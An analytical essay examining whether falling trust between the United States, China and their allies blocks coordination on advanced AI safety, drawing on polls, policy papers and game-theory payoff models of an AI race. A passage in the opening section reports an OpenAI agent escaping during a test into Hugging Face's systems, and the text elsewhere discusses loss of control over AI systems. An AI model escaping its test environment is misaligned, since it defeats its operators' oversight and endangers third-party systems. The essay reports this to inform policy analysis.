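# Whether declining trust between societies undermines coordination on advanced AI safety

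## What is the argument that distrust undermines AI safety coordination?

Advanced AI means general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what developers can build. A single system can write software, answer medical or legal questions, produce images and audio, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Private companies, mainly in the United States and China, make most of the strongest systems. Governments, scientists and some of these companies have discussed for years how to keep the systems from causing serious harm. Much of that discussion concerns coordination between countries, which could range from a telephone warning about an accident to a treaty limiting what anyone may build. Progress has been slow, and a common explanation is that the societies that would have to coordinate distrust each other more every year.

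The explanation is plausible but vague, because "trust" covers several different attitudes and "coordination" covers acts that differ greatly in what they require of a government.

### The risks that cross borders

The case for international coordination on AI rests on harms that cross borders. Many AI failures are local; if a city's benefits software wrongly rejects applicants, that city can fix it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on cross-border harms. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. According to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the report sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic effects on work and human autonomy.

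Within those groups, cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control matter most for relations between states. Attackers can turn a model built in one country against hospitals or power grids in another. A model that helps a small group make a pathogen endangers everyone the pathogen can reach. However, according to Inside Privacy, the review finds substantial uncertainty about how much such help raises the real-world risk, because making these weapons involves practical obstacles that a model does not remove. Loss of control means that a system acts outside the control of the people who run it. In 2026, an AI agent from the American company OpenAI reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and responders contained it with help from an open model by the Chinese company Z.ai. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual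 Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) cites the episode as a reason for rivals to keep talking.

A country could regulate its own laboratories perfectly and still suffer from a failure in another country's. That gives every country a reason to want coordination, but it does not yet show that coordination depends on trust.

### What trust between societies is

Trust between societies is the expectation, held by one society's government, public or experts, that another society will keep cooperating when it could gain by not doing so. The possibility of gain is the most important part of this definition. If Beijing expects Washington to warn it about a runaway AI agent because the agent threatens both countries and Washington loses nothing by giving the warning, Beijing is relying on Washington's interests and needs little trust.

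Trust is also different from liking. In the March 2026 essay *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao Qian, a deputy director at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing, writes that trust in international relations is "never a purely emotional variable" and has to do with institutions and structure. For example, two governments can detest each other and each still expect the other to honour a ceasefire.

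The effect of distrust also depends on who distrusts whom. Trust between governments bears on coordination most directly, because governments sign the agreements. Publics rarely negotiate, but they influence how much opposition a leader faces at home for dealing with a rival. Trust between experts can last even when governments and publics have lost trust in each other. Tsinghua CISS, the centre where Xiao works, counts 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, since October 2019. These are Track II dialogues, in which experts or former officials talk without formally representing their governments. Their survival is easy to overrate, however. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes continuing contact between researchers, including a meeting at Fudan University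 in March 2026, but denies that it amounts to cooperation on AI governance in any policy sense. Companies may also distrust domestic competitors as much as foreign ones, and an agreement between governments would not by itself resolve that distrust.

Trust between societies differs from trust within one. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, reports that trust in media, government and scientific institutions has fallen sharply across democracies over two decades. Writers on AI often move from this domestic decline to a decline in trust between countries without distinguishing them. The two may be connected. The paper argues that states cannot enforce an agreement while they dispute the basic facts about who has complied, and people who no longer share sources of fact will find such disputes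 harder to settle. But a Briton can lose faith in Parliament without changing her mind about China, so surveys of domestic trust are not evidence about trust between countries.

Trust also differs from verification, which means checking that another party keeps an agreement without relying on its word. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, recalls that Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellite imagery and on-site inspections so that neither side had to depend solely on the other's good intentions. No inspector sees everything, however, and a government must either take what inspectors miss on trust or treat it as a risk.

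According to Xiao, Western security thinking treats trust as something that rules and transparency gradually produce, while Chinese diplomatic culture more often treats it as a precondition of cooperation. If that is right, an American and a Chinese negotiator could agree that trust is missing but disagree about what to do next. This is a broad generalisation, and not every Chinese scholar fits it. Dong, who works at the same centre as Xiao, says that "trust first, cooperation later" gets the order wrong.

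### Forms of coordination, from least to most demanding

The least demanding form is the incident warning, in which one government tells another that a serious AI incident has happened or is under way, ideally over an incident channel, a line agreed on beforehand. In September 2026, Xiao proposed starting with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. A warning discloses little, but the government sending it admits a failure and may reveal a weakness before anyone has repaired it.

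Exchanging methods for testing what a model can do and how it behaves under pressure is more demanding, and the risk depends heavily on what is being tested. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve sensitive security information, which could leak to the partner. A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon has to include the steps that weapon-builders find hard. Two rivals could share methods for ordinary reliability testing with far less worry.

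The argument also applies to shared safety frameworks. A safety framework is a written set of risk thresholds, tests and safeguards that a developer or government applies to advanced AI models. To share one, each country must change what its own developers do. If one country complies while the other only pretends to, the first slows its own industry and gets nothing in return.

Mutual limits on development are the most demanding form of coordination, because each side would forgo or delay systems it could otherwise build. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that few existing governance efforts try to constrain the development of the most capable systems, and that most stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. A government that kept to a limit while its rival secretly broke it might fall behind in a technology both consider decisive for their security.

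The main change along this scale is that a country loses more if the other cheats. Coordination on mutual limits could therefore need trust even if coordination on incident warnings does not.

### The argument in four claims

A partial failure is an accident, breach or near miss that falls short of catastrophe and from which others could learn. With that term in hand, the argument runs:

1. Trust between rival societies is falling.
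2. Coordination on AI safety needs trust.
3. Distrust turns partial failures into occasions for blame, so the same failures recur.
4. Distrust blocks the sharing of safety frameworks.

Claims 1 and 2 together establish the conclusion only if the decline takes trust below the level that some form of coordination requires. If Washington and Beijing already trusted each other too little for mutual limits in 2016, a further decline did not make those limits any less achievable, though it may have harmed less ambitious projects. Claim 2 can also mean either that rivals cannot coordinate without trust or, more weakly, that trust makes coordination easier and more likely. The weaker reading is much easier to defend, but it supports a much milder conclusion.

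Claims 3 and 4 describe particular kinds of damage, and they could be true even if the strong form of claim 2 is false. For example, two governments that deeply distrust each other might still sign an agreement, then fail to learn from any of the accidents that followed.

Xiao gives the fullest account of how claim 3 might begin. If an AI system issues a false warning or takes an unintended action in a foreign network, the other government has little time or information to tell a malfunction from an attack, and it may retaliate if it already expects hostility. This argument is about escalation, but claim 3 also says that failures recur. To support that, the argument must also assume that a government that expects accusations will conceal what went wrong, and that others will then fail to fix the same fault in their own systems. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they need separate evidence.

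In support of claim 4, Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that once officials describe AI as a race, speed becomes the priority, information-sharing becomes politically sensitive and work on common risks gets less attention. Each side then duplicates the other's efforts and develops blind spots. Sharing has to mean more than publication. Several American laboratories already post their frameworks online, but it is harder to get a rival to believe and use them. This can fail because, in Dong's view, American terms such as "safety case" and "responsible scaling" have also served as tools of industrial policy, shielding some firms and making export controls look respectable. Washington, meanwhile, finds little reassurance in a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider can check.

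### Who makes the argument

The best-known version comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who spoke at the China Development Forum in Beijing on 24 March 2025. In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, he says he routinely asks the people who lead AI development why they move so fast, given the dangers. Almost all reply that they would rather go carefully, but that their competitors would not slow down and the most ruthless would win. When he asks whether they could trust the superintelligent systems they are building, the same people say yes. Harari calls this a paradox of trust, because humans have thousands of years of experience with one another and almost none with AI, yet the developers trust the AI. He concludes that people should build more trust among themselves before anyone builds superintelligence.

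Harari had told the story before, in an October 2024 conversation in San Francisco transcribed in the Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*. There, the untrusted competitor might be another corporation nearby or another nation across the ocean. According to Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari*, he told an audience in Tokyo in March 2025 that the world's biggest crisis is distrust between humans, and that this distrust is what makes AI so dangerous.

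The developers may not be contradicting themselves. One of them could say that she has better grounds for confidence in her AI than in her competitor because she designs the AI. Harari could reply that, by his definition, a machine counts as AI only if it can learn and change by itself, so its designers cannot settle how it will later behave. That makes the developer's confidence look rash, though not inconsistent. The first answer, "We would slow down if they would", is also open to doubt. A developer might say this because she faces a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, or because she profits from speed and would like someone else to blame. Harari's private conversations are not enough to distinguish the two. His evidence that trust can grow, such as our reliance on strangers to grow our food, may also show reliance on enforcement, since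 food reaches us through contracts, inspectors and courts.

Wilkinson and colleagues give the argument only limited support, because most of the obstacles they describe would remain even if trust increased. They write that geopolitical rivals cannot trust mutual constraints on military capabilities, but they attribute the deadlock mainly to incentives. In their account, the United States has no incentive to bind its AI companies by treaty, because it hosts many of the largest ones and can regulate them at home. China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Each country also hopes for an advantage that the other could not match. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite weak international institutions and private investment that far exceeds regulators' budgets.

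Their account of crises supports claim 3 more strongly. They expect rapid progress only when inaction becomes too costly, perhaps after an AI disaster, and they ask which past disasters led governments to act together. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hurt all the major economies at once, through a mechanism that experts understood, and lasting reforms followed. COVID-19 was large and urgent enough to prompt similar reforms, but governments disputed its origin, treated expertise as partisan and blamed one another, and they built little that would help against the next such threat. Distrust was only part of the reason, since the World Health Organization also lacked enforcement powers. Another Chatham House publication, *Do AI summits work?* (2026), is more hopeful about experts and argues that venues led by scientists can build trust in scientific findings across geopolitical divides.

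The Chinese scholars give distrust more weight. Xiao calls the erosion of trust the most immediate constraint on cooperation and describes two suspicions that reinforce each other. Americans increasingly see Chinese AI as a systemic challenge, while Chinese observers see American rules and alliances as an attempt at containment. Because AI systems are opaque and change quickly, neither side can easily verify what the other intends, so each judges any proposal first by whether it would help the other. Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, finds a persistent lack of strategic trust, along with verification problems, in matters involving both AI and nuclear weapons. Zhao, in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, told a panel in Paris in February 2025 that tensions made the prospects for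 joint work bleak.

These accounts tend to begin with a change in American policy, but a reader in Washington would start with something else. Xiao does criticise both sides, and faults Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda for the government dialogue on AI that the two presidents agreed to start in May 2026.

Although Xiao diagnoses a trust deficit, the March essay calls full strategic trust unrealistic and favours starting narrow technical cooperation without repairing trust first. This would include exchanges of information about AI accidents, whose purpose is "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation." Six months later Xiao still held that official talks need a minimum level of mutual confidence. On the American side, Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in China Daily (2026), argues that the two countries can reduce shared AI risks without broad trust.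 Harari comes closest to the strong reading of claim 2. The specialists mostly hold the weaker view that some coordination needs some trust, but nobody has said exactly how much.

### Four objections

- **Interests decide.** States with opposed world views have acted together on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation, as GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* recalls, so what counts may be whether each side stands to gain.
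- **Verification suffices.** If outsiders can check what a developer has done without seeing its secrets, as Dong hopes, rivals can cooperate while they trust each other very little.
- **Distrust may be warranted.** A rival may really intend to cheat, and then a government that trusted it more would only be easier to exploit.
- **Trust follows from cooperation.** Xiao expects small joint exercises and technical exchanges to reduce mistrust over time, in which case low trust is partly a result of how little the two countries have done together.

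## Is trust between societies falling?

Trust between rival societies has not generally fallen in the mid-2020s, contrary to the argument's first claim. Trust in the United States has fallen steeply since 2022, but mostly among its allies. Opinion of China has risen in many countries over roughly the same years. The American and Chinese publics, whose countries matter most for advanced AI, still think badly of each other and have very little mutual trust, though both seem to have softened a little since 2023 or 2024.

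Most of the evidence for this concerns attitudes that lie close to trust, so the wording of the questions matters a good deal.

### What pollsters ask

Almost no surveys measure trust in the strict sense, which is the expectation that another society would keep cooperating even when it could gain by cheating. The most common question is whether people view a country favourably or unfavourably, which measures something closer to liking. Pew Research Center also asks whether the United States is a reliable partner to the respondent's country, a question that comes closer to trust.

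The World Values Survey, which repeats one questionnaire in dozens of countries every few years, asks respondents how much they trust people of another nationality. They can answer "completely", "somewhat", "not very much" or "not at all". The question doesn't name a nationality, so a Chinese respondent who answers "not very much" may be thinking of Americans, of Japanese, or of nobody in particular. The answers indicate how open people are to foreigners in general, but not whether the Chinese trust Americans less than they did ten years ago.

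The European Commission's older Eurobarometer surveys measured trust between societies better. In several rounds up to the mid-1990s, interviewers asked people in each member country how much they trusted the people of each of the other countries. The averages form a matrix, with a row for each nation that trusts and a column for each nation that is trusted. The matrix need not be symmetrical, since the French may trust the British less than the British trust the French.

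*Cultural Biases in Economic Exchange?* (2009), by the economists Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, used this matrix to test whether countries trade more when their people trust each other more. Some nations are trusting in general, and some are widely trusted, perhaps because they have good courts, which would raise trade anyway. So the economists gave each country a baseline as importer and as exporter, and looked at whether one people trusted another more or less than the two baselines would predict. The higher trust was relative to that prediction, the more the two countries traded and invested in each other's shares and companies.

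Trade could produce trust, since people who do good business with Danes may come to think well of them. To test whether trust also increases trade, Guiso and his co-authors needed something that affects trust but that recent trade could not have caused. They used similarity of religion and of physical appearance, the latter based on old anthropological measurements of height, hair colour and skull shape. The part of trust that these similarities predict was still associated with more trade. This supports their explanation only if religion and appearance don't affect trade in other ways, and religion might, since people of the same faith may want the same goods. They also found that trust mattered more for goods of varying quality, where a buyer has to rely on the seller, than for standard commodities. That fits their explanation, but shared tastes could produce the same pattern, because they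 would also matter more for goods such as cars than for commodities such as copper.

The result supports the weak reading of claim 2, that trust makes coordination easier. But it comes from firms in friendly countries that can turn to courts, and a ministry deciding whether to tell a rival about an AI accident can't. Experiments in which people of different nationalities play games for money test the link between trust and cooperation more directly.

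### Americans and Chinese on each other

American opinion of China fell for a long time before it began to improve. The series in *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally*, by Silver, Schulman and colleagues (2026), starts in 2005, when 43% of Americans had a favourable view. By March 2026 the figure was 27%, but that was six points higher than a year earlier and nearly double the 2023 figure, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026).

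Pew has also long asked Americans whether China is a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States. The share choosing "enemy" was 15% in 2012, 26% in 2020 and 34% in 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Part of the rise between 2020 and 2021 may be an artefact, because Pew switched from telephone to online interviews between those years, and people may speak more politely of a foreign country to a live interviewer. In the online surveys, the share peaked at 42% in 2024 and fell to 28% in January 2026. Only 10% chose "partner" in January 2026, about the same as in 2021, so most of the people who stopped calling China an enemy seem to have moved to "competitor". They have become less hostile, but there is little reason to think they have begun to trust China.

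The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research institute that has polled Americans on foreign policy for about 50 years, reports in *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) that 53% of Americans in July 2025 wanted friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40% a year earlier and the first majority since 2019. Democrats and independents account for most of the change. In the 2025 survey, 66% of Democrats chose cooperation, compared with 33% of Republicans. The Council suggests that Democrats are uneasy with President Trump's version of competition and that voters dislike the effect of tariffs on prices. If so, much of the shift reflects views of US policy, and we learn little from it about how Americans expect China's government to behave. A 2023 Council survey is more useful on that point, finding that only 19% of Americans were confident that China would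 deal responsibly with world problems.

The 53% also partly reflects the question's wording, which offered only cooperation or limiting China's power. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* that, given the option of cooperating when possible and limiting the other country when necessary, 60% of Americans and 61% of Chinese chose it.

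Chinese opinion is harder to measure because, as Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, a closed media environment and self-censorship may affect what people tell pollsters. Of the 1,002 adults in mainland China they surveyed by telephone between April and June 2025, 17% called the United States a friend of China and 83% said it was not. On 12 May, during the fieldwork, Washington and Beijing agreed to lower tariffs. The share answering "friend" was 13% before the announcement and 20% afterwards. With so few respondents in each group, this seven-point gap is not far outside sampling error, but support for friendly cooperation also rose, from 18% to 28%.

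Chinese views of America have probably worsened over the longer run. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) compares a favourable rating of 39% in 2020 with one of 23.5% in 2024. However, the two figures come from different organisations and do not form a single series, so the size of any decline is unknown.

*Chinese Outlook on International Security* (Xiao, Dong et al., 2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, provides the best repeated measure. Chinese respondents' average rating of the United States on a five-point favourability scale rose from 1.85 in 2024 to 2.38 in 2025, the highest in three years of polling. That is still low, since 4 means "somewhat favourable". In 2025 the researchers added a neutral answer to some questions, which tends to raise a low average. They adjusted the older data to compensate, but a small part of the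 rise could still come from the change of format. Chinese suspicion of American motives remains strong, and 79% of the 2,000 respondents agreed that Washington is trying to contain China's development.

The Tsinghua researchers also ran an experiment in which some respondents read a positive, neutral or negative news report about trade with the United States before giving an overall rating out of 100. People who read no report gave 40.7, compared with 35.3 after a negative report, 48.1 after a positive one and 49.8 after a neutral one. If a single report can move opinion by five to nine points, some of the movement in yearly polls may reflect that month's news, and governments, especially one that controls its press, have some power to change opinion.

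### The United States and its allies

Views of the United States and China have moved in opposite directions in a number of countries. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023. By spring 2026, the median share with a favourable view of the United States had fallen from 58% to 36%, while the median for China had risen from 32% to 46%. Neither the United States nor China is among the 20.

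China's gains are partly a recovery from very low ratings during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they are uneven. Silver and colleagues find that people in richer countries tend to like China less. Only 11% of Japanese have a favourable view of China, and in Israel the figure has dropped from 66% in 2019 to 19%.

In *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, Wike, Silver and colleagues (2026) report that the share of Canadians who called the United States a reliable partner fell from 83% in 2022 to 35% in 2026. The European figures are below, alongside the share who view the United States favourably.

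| Country | Reliable partner, 2021 | Reliable partner, 2022 | Reliable partner, 2026 | Favourable view, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 62% | 83% | 31% | 19% |
| Netherlands | 80% | 88% | 41% | 25% |
| Germany | 72% | 83% | 39% | 27% |
| Italy | 70% | 73% | 34% | 31% |
| Spain | 60% | 68% | 31% | 30% |
| France | 65% | 62% | 27% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 72% | 82% | 49% | 41% |
| Poland | not asked | 85% | 57% | 49% |
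| Greece | 56% | 52% | 48% | 37% |
| Hungary | not asked | 59% | 65% | 58% |

Pew's headline comparison starts from 2022, when America's reputation in much of Europe was unusually good, probably because of its support for Ukraine after the Russian invasion. Measured from 2021, the Swedish drop is 31 points rather than 52. That is still large, and most of the other countries had similar drops. America's rating barely changed in Greece and rose in Hungary.

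In nine of the ten countries, more people call the United States a reliable partner than view it favourably (last column), and in France the two shares are equal. The gap is large in the Philippines, where 81% call it reliable and 56% view it favourably. People can evidently separate the two judgements, so a fall in favourability is only a rough guide to a fall in trust.

European trust in America has also been low before. Wike and colleagues report that 60% of Germans in 2023 thought the United States took the interests of countries like theirs into account, against 23% in 2026. Between 2002 and 2007, around the invasion of Iraq, the figure ranged from 27% to 53%, and it later recovered. Most or all of the 2026 interviews also took place after the United States and Israel began their war with Iran, and in some countries attitudes worsened as the war went on. Some of this distrust may therefore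 fade when the war ends or the president leaves office. But it is hard to make long agreements with a partner whose reliability depends on each election, and Europeans may now permanently see the United States as such a partner.

The steepest measured decline in trust is between the United States and the countries most likely to join it in common AI standards, contrary to the usual account.

### Trust in other countries to regulate AI

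In spring 2025 Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53% had some or a lot of trust in the EU, 37% in the United States and 27% in China. Pew did not ask the question in China.

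In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey, only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI, and 76% did not. Views were less one-sided outside the rich world. More people trusted China than the United States in Indonesia (64% to 54%), South Africa (57% to 50%) and Mexico (38% to 24%), while in Nigeria the two were level at 79%.

It is easy to read too much into these numbers, because someone may think Beijing can control its own AI companies and still expect it to break a promise to Washington. In Greece, 22% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI and 34% trusted China, which shows how much the question is about competence. General feelings about a country also affect the answers. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. America's overall ratings have fallen again since the poll,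 so its rating on AI has probably fallen too, but a single round of polling cannot show a trend.

### Trust at home is another matter

People who say that trust is collapsing often mean trust in their own country's institutions. The largest study of this, *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson et al., 2025), combined more than 3,000 surveys from 143 countries, covering 1958 to 2019, using a statistical model that puts differently worded questions on a common scale. In democracies, trust in parliaments fell by about nine percentage points between 1990 and 2019, and trust in governments and parties also declined. Trust in the police rose by about 13 points, and trust in courts and civil services held steady or improved. The decline in domestic trust is therefore mostly limited to representative institutions.

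Writers cite figures like these as evidence about international trust because a "global decline in trust" can mean either a decline within many countries or a decline between them. Domestic and international trust also change at different rates. Trust in parliaments fell nine points over three decades, while German trust in the United States fell more than 40 points in four years. Falling trust in parliament could still make a treaty harder to ratify, but that is a different argument from the one about rivals distrusting each other.

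### Whether the two publics want to cooperate on AI

Low trust does not stop people from wanting an agreement. In *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that 77% of Republican voters favoured President Trump directly negotiating AI rules with China. In the same poll, 83% worried that foreign adversaries, criminals or others could exploit advanced AI to harm Americans. The two answers are consistent, since people who fear what a rival might do have good reason to want rules for it. However, the sponsor is an advocacy group that favours regulation, and naming Trump in the question encourages Republicans to say yes.

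Other polls suggest that Americans support cooperation on AI, but less than they support keeping AI out of rivals' hands. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, 55% supported coordinating standards with allies and 26% opposed it, while 61% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans backed export controls on AI to adversaries. The survey had no question about coordinating with China. American Compass, a conservative think tank, found widespread opposition to exporting advanced AI chips, and 54% of Americans said it is important to win the AI race. By contrast, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters in April 2026 would accept stricter rules even at some risk to America's lead. That is support for regulation at home, which does not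 require trust in China.

A survey by the University of Maryland is more informative about an actual treaty, because respondents considered arguments for and against before giving their final answer. The proposed treaty would ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and create an international agency to enforce the ban. Majorities of 60% to 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that enemies might gain the upper hand, but 74% still favoured the treaty. The promise of enforcement may explain part of that support, since voters would have to rely less on the other side's word.

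There is little comparable evidence from China. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of students at elite Chinese universities, respondents tended to think that AI will not develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States, though about a quarter expected it to develop safely either way. They also ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction. The wider public seems to have similar priorities. In the Tsinghua survey, 60% rated strategic competition with the United States a high or very high threat to China, and 30% said the same of uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI. A Chinese leader who wanted an AI agreement would probably face little public resistance, but also little public pressure to reach one.

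### What officials believe

Officials, not the people surveyed, would negotiate an incident channel and decide whether to believe a warning that came through it. They read intelligence reports, remember past negotiations and know which promises the other side kept. They may therefore trust the other side much less than the public does, or more on a narrow matter where the two governments have a record of dealing honestly. Favourability ratings would not show either difference. They also combine dislike of a country's politics, resentment of its tariffs and doubt about its word, and only the last is distrust in the relevant sense.

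Surveys of experts come a little closer to measuring trust between governments. In December 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, surveyed 79 former American officials and China specialists. *Surveying the Experts* reports that none of them thought China views the United States as a close partner. But these were former officials and specialists from the American side, and they were describing Beijing's general attitude. Learning whether serving officials expect the other government to keep a particular AI agreement requires looking at what the two governments have agreed to and whether they kept to it.

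Surveys show that Americans' trust in the Chinese had stopped falling by about 2024. Any later failure of coordination therefore has to be explained by trust being low rather than falling, or by officials becoming more suspicious while their publics became less so.

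## Why would distrust stop rivals who both want safety?

Two governments can both want a slower and safer approach to AI and still race, because each would rather race than be the only one to hold back. If each would hold back once it was sure the other would too, then distrust is what stops them, and reassurance would be enough. But a government that would use its rival's restraint to get ahead would race however much it trusted the rival.

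### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two states each decide whether to race for the most dangerous AI systems or hold back. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other faces the same choices and payoffs. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race (trust dilemma) | 3 | 2 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 |

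In the trust dilemma, a state that is sure what its rival will do does the same. If the rival holds back, holding back gives a payoff of 4 and racing gives 3. If the rival races, racing gives 2 and holding back gives 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state can gain by changing course alone.

In practice a government is rarely sure. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then yields 4p on average, and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is at least as good when

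4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p),

which simplifies to p ≥ 2/3. This is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the other side's cooperation at which cooperating is the better choice.

If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, the condition becomes 4p ≥ 5p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Each state races even if it is certain that the other will hold back, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The two may well distrust each other, with good reason, but they would still race if that distrust were removed.

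In the trust dilemma, a fall in trust from 70% to 60% ends the two states' cooperation. Larger falls can leave their behavior unchanged. Both states still hold back after a fall from 95% to 70%, and both are already racing before a fall from 60% to 20%.

The threshold depends on two differences in the table. A state that holds back while its rival races loses 2 compared with racing too, and a state that holds back when its rival does gains 1 compared with cheating. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. If the loss were only 0.1, the threshold would be about 9%. Incident warnings need much less trust than mutual limits on development because a state loses little if it shares them and its rival doesn't.

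### How distrust grows between states that mean no harm

A state must estimate p from its rival's actions and from what it thinks the rival wants. Political scientists who study mistrust, among them Andrew Kydd in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, therefore start from uncertainty about motives. The rival may want only security, which gives it the payoffs of the trust dilemma, or it may want to dominate, which gives it those of the prisoner's dilemma and means it will never hold back. So p can be no higher than the probability that the rival wants only security.

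Suppose a government puts that probability at 80%, and the rival then starts a large military AI programme. A state bent on domination would certainly start one, but a state that wanted only security might also do so out of fear, perhaps half the time. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the 80% falls to 67%. A second such programme lowers it to 50%, well below the threshold of two-thirds. The government now races as well, and its rival draws the same conclusion about it, even though both may have wanted only security from the start. This is the spiral of arming, in which each side treats the other's precautions as evidence of hostility.

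AI makes this kind of misreading easy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. They also argue that many Americans already believe a race is under way, while China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If they are right, Washington's estimate of p is too low, and acting on that estimate could provoke the race Washington fears.

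Others see more of a race. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has a roadmap towards superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. Foreign observers often treat a company's plans as government policy, though the two are different. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports, for instance, that Chinese military researchers have treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

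Promises do little to stop the spiral, because a state that planned to cheat would make them too. A costly signal does more. This is an act that a state wanting only security would accept, but a state bent on domination would usually refuse because it would have to give up too much. An example is ending a programme whose main use is to gain a surprise lead. If every security-seeking rival would end the programme, but only one in four of the others would, the government whose estimate has fallen to 50% should raise it to 80% when it sees its rival do so.

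Patell and Guest examine whether signals like this could work with very powerful AI. They focus less on the race than on its aftermath, and ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead to threaten their survival. They see two difficulties. First, the gains from dominance might be so large that an aggressive government would accept almost any ordinary sacrifice to look restrained, then break its word once it had the lead. Second, a signal reveals only the intentions of today's leaders, who may be replaced or may change their minds once overwhelming power is within reach.

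Steps that make the feared action very difficult or impossible would not depend on anyone's intentions. Reassurance also seems more promising in realistic cases, where adversaries doubt that a decisive lead is possible or that the United States will get one. An adversary in that position needs only enough reassurance to make war look like the worse option, which is far less than complete trust.

### Which game is the AI race?

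People who disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma mostly disagree about how dangerous it is to race alone. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0, winning is worth 1, and losing control of the winning system is worth −9. If d is the chance of losing control, a state that races alone has an expected payoff of (1 − d) − 9d, which is positive only when d is below 10%. Someone who puts d at 5% will see a prisoner's dilemma, provided that being beaten is also bad, while someone who puts it at 20% will see a trust dilemma, even if they agree on every other fact about the United States and China.

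*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the best-known case for the trust dilemma. It borrows two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On these assumptions, Katzke and Futerman argue, even the leader should fear a race. A rival facing permanent defeat might attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overturn democracy at home. A state confident that its rival would hold back would have no reason to run these risks.

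In their account, the choice to cooperate depends on the probability that the other side will cooperate. They illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which does not match the game they describe.) With these payoffs, the trust threshold, above which cooperating is the better choice, is one-ninth, or about 11%. This fits their conclusion that verification could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible.

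However, another of their examples requires much more trust. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. Stopping would be better only if the chance of China building superintelligence were below 10%, so the trust threshold is 90%.

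The two examples differ so much because a decisive military advantage makes both racing and being left behind more frightening. Katzke and Futerman's argument works only if the effect on the fear of racing is stronger. Their argument about democracy may also matter little to leaders who expect to be the ones in charge.

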